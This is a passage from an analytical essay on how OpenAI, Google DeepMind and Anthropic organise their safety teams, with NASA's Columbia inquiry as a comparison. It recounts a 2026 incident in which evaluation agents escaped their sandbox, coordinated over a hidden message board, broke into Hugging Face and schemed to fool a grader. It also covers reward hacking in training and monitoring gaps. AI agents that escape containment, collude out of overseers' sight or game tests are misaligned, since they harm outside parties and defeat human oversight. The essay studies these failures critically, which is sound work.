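The timing of the checks may be a case of path dependence. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft built their review around the release of a model, which made sense when a model in a laboratory could do little harm. The 2023 framework added tests throughout training, but the 2025 version tied its main reports to deployments. Launch dates and published system cards gave staff more reason to organise their work around releases. The attack on Hugging Face then happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

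If this was a habit, OpenAI broke it. Within weeks it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the groups that share the chips will have a lasting reason to ask for less monitoring.

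## OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the executive who already ran its alignment research. A dispute over whether the company had disbanded Preparedness followed a few weeks later. News of the merger came out the same week that OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, but most of the failures behind the attack came before the merger.

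### Who the safety teams answer to

The first change came in March, when Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees by then, according to the publication's organisation chart, which Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy compile.

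The safety teams probably passed to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, since he rearranged them in July. Chen's job had included safety since 2025, when Altman asked him to explore the limits of both performance and safety and to bring research closer to product development, according to heise online's *All about global growth*.

In his July memo, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported all this on 10 July. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

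| Period in 2026 | Reporting line, from the head of safety systems upwards |
|---|---|
| Until March | Johannes Heidecke → Sam Altman |
| March to July | Heidecke → Mark Chen (probably) → Altman |
| From July | Saachi Jain (interim) → Mia Glaese → Chen → Altman |

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the rules OpenAI uses to reward a model's behaviour in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Glaese's alignment researchers already belonged to the research division, so the merger mattered most for the people who test models and build safeguards.

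Superalignment closed after its leaders resigned, but the 2026 reorganisation came before the resignation, so the loss of a leader can't explain it. Chen wrote in the memo that the reorganisation was needed because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", release cycles had become much shorter, and coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. These reasons fit outside pressure better than path dependence. Altman and Chen also changed the organisation chart twice in about four months, so earlier choices had hardly fixed the structure in place.

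The merger left the Safety Advisory Group as the one route around the new managers. The group still makes its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, so a worrying test result can reach Altman even if Glaese and Chen disagree with it. But the group's strength depends on its members, and Axios noted that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left OpenAI in July.

### The argument for working inside research

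Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published after the attack, provides the best support for this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it. The training system scored the copy as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's researchers later searched the records and found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the attacking models.

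A tester who receives the finished model can report such a habit but can't easily remove it, whereas someone who works with the training group might notice it within days and change the reward. The model that did most of the attacking was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety team that only checked models before launch would not have checked it.

Frequent releases strengthen the argument for merging the teams. If a company releases models every few weeks, a separate safety team that hears about each model late has to choose between delaying the release and approving it in a hurry. OpenAI had already compressed its tests of GPT-4o in 2024, when it released models less often.

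The new reporting line also has an advantage over some of OpenAI's earlier ones. Murati, who oversaw both safety and products after 2020, could settle disputes between the two on her own. In July 2026 Greg Brockman led the product teams and also took charge of how OpenAI sells its products. If Glaese and Chen object to one of his launches, the dispute will be between senior executives, and Altman will probably have to settle it.

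### The argument for a separate team

That advantage disappears when the dispute is inside research. Suppose Jain wants to stop a training run for two weeks to investigate a strange result. The people who would lose that time also work for Chen, whose job is to produce better models. Jain's objection has to pass through two managers whose plans it would upset, and it does not have to reach Altman. According to The Next Web, critics of the merger made a similar argument, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

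In 2024, critics had made nearly the opposite complaint. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, Aaron Holmes of The Information saw good reason for scepticism, partly because the new structure seemed to concentrate more power directly under Altman. The two complaints are compatible, because a safety team needs the chief executive's attention when a manager is ignoring it but also some protection from the chief executive when he is the one in a hurry.

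Another argument for a separate team, less related to conflict, is that a head of safety with no models to build has more time to collect signs of danger than a vice president who also runs research. These signs often turn up in different places, and each may look minor to the group that finds it, so somebody has to consider them together and have the authority to act.

### NASA's independent engineers

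NASA faced the same choice after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing soon after launch. Engineers asked three times during the flight for pictures of the damage, but the shuttle's managers never obtained any.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and managers who decided whether a problem was serious also had to keep to a schedule. The board told NASA to set up an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would alone be able to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready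 to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board had reason to doubt that a milder remedy would work. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an earlier commission had also called for a stronger safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but many safety staff still depended on the programmes they were checking.

After Columbia, NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers through written warrants. It later replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the directors of its field centres, which was looser than the board had proposed. The best-known test came in June 2006, before a launch of the shuttle Discovery, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might break off again. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled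 them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had not fought the decision further because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

Independence let NASA's engineers take their objection in writing to Griffin, the head of the agency. He could still overrule it, and did, but he had to do so under his own name. At OpenAI, by contrast, Glaese or Chen could turn down a request from Jain without leaving any record that outsiders, or even Altman, would see.

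The shuttle's later safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing anyone, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (111/113)²², or about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

The comparison has other limits. The shuttle had detailed written requirements, so an engineer could point to the one that a manager wanted to waive, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves much more to judgement. The shuttle also flew only a few times a year.

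Still, the NASA case shows that where safety staff work and whom they report to are separate decisions, though OpenAI made them together. An engineer can work with the shuttle programme every day and report to someone outside it. OpenAI could likewise put its testers in the training groups and have the testers' head report to Altman, or to an executive with no release dates to meet. Chen's reasons explain why safety staff should work close to the models, but not why the head of research should be able to overrule them.

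### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents.

The agents shared only an internal store from which they could install software. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another there. The table shows OpenAI's account of what followed alongside the company's management changes.

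| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security |
| 12 May | Leave the first request on what becomes a message board | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the software store | Around this time, an internal team notices board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the store | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
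| 4–7 July | Overload the store until it fails | Responders find the break-in, rebuild the store and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Start a new board and get back onto the internet | |
| 10 July | Find and share 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Wired reports the merger and Heidecke's exit |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–21 July | | New alerts lead OpenAI to the connection, which it discloses |

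Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

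Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, and at the attack's height about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned it.

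Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not give them a way in. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the break-in. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The agents then organised several large projects to fool the scoring program, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments.

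The July merger is very unlikely to have caused any of these events, because the message board was already two months old and on-call staff had made their decision about the June alert at least a week before the merger. The March change came before all of these events, so the dates don't rule it out as a cause. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone would have taken the June alert to Altman under the old reporting line.

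### Structure, speed, habit and difficulty

The finding most relevant to structure is that the warnings were scattered. An internal team saw part of the problem in May, on-call responders saw more of it in June, and another investigation in July uncovered an administrator-level break-in. Even then, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board. OpenAI has since promised to specify who must join the response to a misbehaving model and who may pause or end the work, which is an admission that both points were unclear.

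This supports giving one person a complete overview. It offers little support for a separate safety team, because Heidecke's group still had its own head in May and June. OpenAI has not said that anyone told Heidecke about the alerts, and a separate safety team that isn't told about a security alert is no better placed to act on it than an embedded one. The alerts went to security staff, but the behaviour they revealed was a problem for alignment researchers, so the most important division may have been between those two groups. Wired's account of the July memo mentions only safety teams.

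The evidence on speed is thinner but suggestive. OpenAI found the break-in on 5 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, in the week it launched GPT-5.6. Two days was enough time to block the flaw that the agents had used, but probably not to investigate why hundreds of agents had been writing to one another. But no published evidence shows that the launch hurried anyone, and the main attacker was not GPT-5.6.

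Habit may explain the June decision better than haste does. OpenAI's researchers had seen models cheat on tests for about a decade and had patched most of the tricks they found, so an on-call engineer may have seen agents probing a network during a hacking test as more of the same. NASA's managers had come to think similarly about foam, which had struck earlier shuttles without destroying one. A new reporting line does not fix this by itself, although someone outside the routine is more likely to find such events strange.

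Containing the agents would have been technically difficult under any organisational structure. They escaped through flaws in the software store that its maker did not know about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will fix this. Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted. These companies organise their safety staff differently, so OpenAI's structure was probably not the main reason its agents escaped.

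But difficulty is a poor excuse for the slow discovery, because OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. It had used this software chiefly on agents that write code for its staff. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight and has an interest in showing that its new system works. But it is also, in effect, conceding that the means of catching the attack existed and that it was not using them in the right place. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR reported in October, and OpenAI widened its coverage.

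Most of this evidence on the organisation comes from OpenAI itself. The terms of the METR inquiry excluded the earlier training incidents, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, and how OpenAI investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although Wijk and colleagues stated that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their decisions about the draft.

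A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. That criticism is fair about the management but too harsh on the findings about the agents, which became public even though they embarrassed OpenAI. The Columbia board had 13 members, a staff of more than 120 and nearly seven months, and it could examine who had refused the engineers' requests. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet had the chance to ask who decided on 27 June that the test could go on.

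### The firings of October

OpenAI's relations with outside investigators then came into dispute. On 1 October, the company confirmed in a statement to CBS News that it had parted with three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

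The dismissed researchers replied with an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They feared that the company's internal and public statements about their dismissal had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety, as they used to. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), summarised the letter and the dispute.

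Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

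Both sides could be telling the truth. A researcher can share information that company rules protect while sincerely trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI has not published what the three shared or whether it had punished other employees for similar lapses, and outsiders would need to know both to judge the dispute.

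Whether OpenAI or the three fired employees were right matters less for the staff who remain. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and collect records. An employee who is unsure what the three did wrong has a strong reason to tell the next investigator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with outside testers. Outside scrutiny did not end altogether, since METR's report on the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring appeared three weeks after the firings became public.

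Other evidence about the culture supports the same conclusion, though it too comes mostly from critics. In August, Wired described the reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models as messy, according to Axios. A messy transition can weaken oversight even if the final design is sound, because for a while people don't know whom to tell about problems. David Robinson, another former employee, criticised OpenAI in a resignation essay in The Atlantic. The company's old exit agreements could have made publishing it very expensive for him.

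On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The June alert and the July break-in help the state's case, because by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had seized control of a system they were only supposed to use. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaw, and that the agents then found another that nobody knew about. If the case goes forward, the court may learn more than METR could, because the state can demand internal messages and question under oath the staff who handled the alerts.

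## Google and DeepMind

Google's safety teams came from two places that had little to do with each other for years, whereas OpenAI's all grew out of one small laboratory. Google Research in California studied bias, privacy and other harms from AI systems already in use. Safety researchers at DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, worried about AI systems that might one day escape their developers' control. When Google merged its main AI laboratories in 2023, DeepMind's safety researchers stayed together and their team kept growing, but Google Research's best-known ethics team had already lost both its leaders.

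### A contract to control AGI

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind. Facebook had offered more, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, so DeepMind's founders had leverage to ask for more than money. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman obtained an ethics board and a promise that Google would not use their technology for weapons. A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, 9to5Google reported from a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843. The contract also stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

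On paper, this gave the board more power than any safety team at OpenAI ever had, because the board would have controlled the technology rather than just advised the people who did. But it would have gained that control only after someone declared that a system was AGI. The contract and the board's membership were also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was honoring the agreement.

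The founders wanted something firmer and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The LessWrong review describes significant tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around 2017. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, already sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

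Two smaller checks also weakened or ended. In 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society, with outside fellows, to study the effects of AI on privacy, fairness and the economy. The unit published research and gave advice but did not approve projects. DeepMind later dropped the name, though some of its ethicists kept working there. DeepMind's health unit had a panel of outside reviewers from 2016, but the panel's independence depended on DeepMind's independence from Google. Google disbanded the panel in 2019 after taking over the health unit, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

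### Google's outside council and its Ethical AI team

Google had disbanded another group of outside advisers earlier the same month. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member council on the ethics of advanced technology. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google abolished the whole council nine days after announcing it. The council could only give advice, so abolishing it removed little power, but Google did not try again with different members.

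Margaret Mitchell started the Ethical AI team in Google Research in 2017. Timnit Gebru joined the next year as co-lead. She had just shown, with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, that commercial face-classification programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues invented the model card, a short document for users that describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly.

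In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and others finished a paper with the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big. They argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change get little of the benefit. Text collected from the web over-represents the people who write the most online, and the collections had grown too large for anyone to document. They also argued that the models choose words by statistical likelihood, without reference to meaning, but readers take fluent text as a sign of thought. They recommended putting more effort into choosing and documenting data before building anything larger. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019.

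The paper passed an internal review in October. In November a vice president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women, telling colleagues that their work on diversity was making no difference. On 2 December Google cited that email and told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

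Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that it was sent for review a day before the deadline when Google required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google rarely enforced that rule. Dean may well have been right about the missing research, but authors usually fix such gaps in a revision, and the conference accepted the paper. Google had asked for it to be withdrawn and would not tell Gebru, the co-lead of its ethics team, who wanted the withdrawal.

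Mitchell began searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The day before it fired her, Google put its responsible-AI researchers under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru, resigned in April.

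Google still planned to expand its AI ethics research, announcing in May that it aimed to double the staff to about 200. But two leaders who had been willing to dispute the company's direction in public were gone, and their successors knew the dispute had ended with those departures.

### DeepMind's technical safety team

DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016. Shane Legg had worried about the subject before he helped found the company in 2010, when such an interest could damage a researcher's reputation. One of the team's early papers was about agents that learn to resist being switched off, and another introduced simple grid games in which an agent can earn a high score by behaving dangerously. Team members also worked with OpenAI on learning from human preferences.

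By the early 2020s the work was split between two teams. The Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team worked on cases where people find it hard to tell what they want or whether they are getting it.

The team also lost two prominent people, though neither departure broke it up. Jan Leike left and was leading alignment at OpenAI by 2021. Geoffrey Irving, who led Scalable Alignment, moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute in early 2024 (UKTN, 2024).

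### What the merger combined

Pichai announced on 20 April 2023 that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, until then part of Google Research. Google said the new unit, Google DeepMind, would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. Hassabis became the new unit's chief executive, and Dean gave up management to become chief scientist.

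The two lines of safety work stayed separate after the merger. DeepMind's safety team joined the new unit, with Hassabis still its chief executive. The responsible-AI researchers stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika, while many of the people building the models they studied moved to the new unit.

Google's Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people led by Jen Gennai, checked projects against the company's AI principles. Gennai left that role in January 2024, and Google then divided the team, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90 per cent of the staff moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, about three people stayed, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

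In April, a year after the merger, Google moved its responsible-AI researchers to Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the move was meant to bring them closer to the people building the models. He also said that other responsibility teams had moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing.

DeepMind had meanwhile gathered its technical staff into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, announced in February 2024 and led by Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. By August it had three parts. Gemini Safety trained the company's current Gemini models to behave safely. Voices of All in Alignment studied how a model should serve people whose values differ. The AGI Safety and Alignment team, now led by Rohin Shah, did longer-range research and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Legg was the team's executive sponsor.

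By its own count, the AGI safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in a little over a year and a half. It had between 30 and 50 people in August 2024, depending on who was counted as a member, which implies that it had between 16 and 26 at the start of 2023. OpenAI's Superalignment team, with roughly 25 members, was probably smaller.

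### The Frontier Safety Framework

Shah's team led the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. It defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model without added safeguards could cause severe harm. Testers set an alert threshold below each level to leave time for a response. For example, if they believed that a model able to solve ten of twelve hard hacking problems would seriously help criminals, they might set the alert at seven. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan and take it to a senior council.

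| Group, as of 2025 | Main job | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment | Researches alignment, develops the framework, runs dangerous-capability tests | Rohin Shah |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King |
| AGI Safety Council | Considers extreme risks and reviews how Google applies the framework | Shane Legg |

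The framework allows either council, or a third one that covers all of Google, to approve a response plan. The people who run the tests therefore don't make the final decision, but they can bring a bad result to executives whose job is to hear it. Ibrahim and Legg were long-serving DeepMind leaders, which probably helped.

Google revised the framework twice in 2025. In February it added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it, to the risks the framework covers. In September it added harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The risks of internal use became clear to OpenAI ten months later, when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

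The framework's weakness is that much of it only describes what Google aims to do. Critics pointed out in 2024 that it contained no firm commitments. Its creators agreed, but argued that the science was too immature to support any and that the tests mattered more. That defence is reasonable only if outsiders can see the tests.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. When the report came out weeks later, an AI governance expert told Fortune it was "meager" and "worrisome". Google said the first release had been experimental, although anyone could use the model. In a fuller account, Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which the public needed to know at launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made to governments at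 a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Google had evidently done the tests but failed to publish the results promptly. That is better than not testing, but prompt publication matters more when a framework has few firm commitments. The company did better in November 2025, when it published a separate report on the framework's tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Google (2026) says that experts review its AI launches before release.

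### A seat at the table

Google published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025. The same day, Hassabis and Manyika announced new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. Google had adopted those prohibitions in 2018 after employees protested against a military contract. DeepMind's founders had asked for a ban on military use four years earlier.

The change mattered in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Alex Turner, a researcher on the AGI safety team, spent his vacation days writing a 25-page alternative. It would have set limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and created a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled this body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any override.

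In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but they never gave him an assessment. More than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, and in late April the press reported that Google had signed a deal. The contract says the military "should not" use the models in certain ways. Turner, who considers this wording unenforceable, resigned.

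More broadly, Turner disputes a belief that Hassabis formed after losing the fight for independence. Hassabis doubted that a board of overseers would act rightly in a crisis, and came to rely on mutual trust and having a say in decisions. Turner answers that an insider with a say faces the same pressure, with shares in the company and colleagues to please, and operates with less transparency. He also points out that Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had refused him a board.

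The founders' 2014 promise had no visible effect on the Pentagon deal, which was close to the situation it was meant to cover. One contract isn't enough to show that the seat was worthless, since Hassabis may have blocked other deals that nobody outside heard of. Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. His story also shows how narrow the safety team's influence was. Studying how to control a model was part of the team's work, but a member who wanted to propose controls on its buyers had to write to the chief executive in his own time.

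### The changes of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. He became its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a memo quoted by ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and would now focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, replaced Hassabis and reports directly to Pichai.

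Fortune (2026) reported that Dean left the same day with several senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Alphabet is investing. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. Turner welcomed Dean's exit because Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, but Turner acknowledged that no public information links the exit to the Pentagon deal.

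Google was under heavy pressure at the time. Co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of employees in April to move faster, and by August the company had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it still lagged behind rivals, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

Three weeks after the change of leadership, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Its members feared losing independence and seeing less of the Gemini developers' work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. Some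 asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google replied that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" and that this would strengthen their contribution to safety. This argument has some merit, because trust and safety was already part of global affairs in 2024, and most of the Responsible Innovation team had moved there. A single department may find it easier to apply one standard to every Google product.

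But in 2024 Google had moved responsible-AI staff into DeepMind for nearly the opposite reason, to bring them closer to the models. Both arguments could be right for different work. Rules for advertisers can be written from anywhere, but someone testing whether an unfinished model helps with nerve agents needs access to the model and probably needs to talk to the people training it. Google has now moved its chemical and biological testers away from the people developing the models. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the move to early September. The testers now also work under executives who have to defend the company to governments, which is harder to do after a worrying test result.

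### Why the technical team kept its form

Shah's team went through the merger and, so far, the changes of 2026 without a reported break-up. Farquhar and Shah (2026) announced in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was hiring for multiple roles. Google's wealth can't explain the difference between this team and the ethics staff, because the same parent company paid for both.

Google's money helps explain why Shah's team avoided the troubles of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In early 2025 Shah's team said that none of its projects were short of computing power, which few researchers at OpenAI could have said. Shah estimated that a modest increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and earns enough from advertising that it did not have to choose between safety experiments and its next round of investment.

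Public conflict is a good explanation for what happened to Gebru and Mitchell, but it explains the later changes poorly. The Responsible Innovation team had no comparable public quarrel with management before Google divided it, and the 90 people on the responsibility team objected only after they heard about their move.

The technical team's way of working makes such quarrels less likely. Farquhar and Shah write that the team prefers knowledge to advocacy. For example, they say it studied when training a model on its own written reasoning is risky, where others might have built a demonstration to prove that the practice is bad. They describe this attitude partly to attract applicants who share it. A team that hires people who would rather produce evidence than campaign will have fewer fights with managers, keep their trust and go on hiring similar people. Shah is also fairly optimistic. He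 told Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects researchers to see most serious alignment problems coming and to have time to work on them.

People who dislike campaigning may also be slow to raise an alarm when their evidence is incomplete. Turner did campaign, and he left. But his dispute was over military contracts and he did not lead the team, so his case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a safety lead who publicly opposed a model's release.

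Being useful to Google has protected a safety team's work better than the team itself. Google still publishes its safety reports as model cards, the format that Mitchell and Gebru's team invented, years after firing Mitchell. The responsibility team was moved out of DeepMind even though it ran tests that Google plainly needs. Shah's team has one practical advantage, because much of its research requires access to the internals of unreleased models. Moving the team to a policy department would immediately and visibly stop that research.

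Leadership explains the most if it means the executives above the team. Shah's team carried on after losing Leike and Irving, but Hassabis ran DeepMind for sixteen years and Legg, a co-founder, sponsored the team's work. Gebru and Mitchell worked under Dean, who sided against them in their dispute with Google. The merger then put Hassabis, who had supported safety research from the start, in charge of the combined laboratory. If Pichai had chosen Dean instead, the technical team would have had to win over a new chief while everyone was rushing to respond to ChatGPT.

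Hassabis's move is therefore a real test, although it happened only four months ago. According to a comment quoted in 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, Mallaby thinks the move only made official that Kavukcuoglu was running the research, as he had been for some time. If so, the safety team may notice little change. The transfer of the responsibility team so soon afterwards is less reassuring, but Google has not said when it made that decision.

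The technical team's survival looks more like imprinting than path dependence. DeepMind's founders cared about dangerous AI in 2010, and the laboratory still paid people to study it after Google had absorbed most of the rest of the organization. DeepMind's lost independence is a better candidate for path dependence. Google would have given up little by agreeing to a separate legal structure in 2014. Each year after that, DeepMind relied more on Google's chips and Google relied more on DeepMind's models, so separation became harder for both. After 2023, it would have meant Google giving up its main AI laboratory.

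The years of negotiation suggest that control of DeepMind was still an open question after the sale, at least in the founders' minds, although Google may never have intended to give up control. Hassabis is still chairman, but Kavukcuoglu now makes the day-to-day decisions, and he was not one of the founders who had bargained with Google for an ethics board.

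## Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, could write their own safety rules, whereas DeepMind's founders had to bargain with a parent company. This makes Anthropic the best available test of whether a founding commitment to safety lasts. All seven co-founders and the main safety groups they started are still there. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to stop building more powerful models if it could not make them safe.

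### The safety groups and their managers

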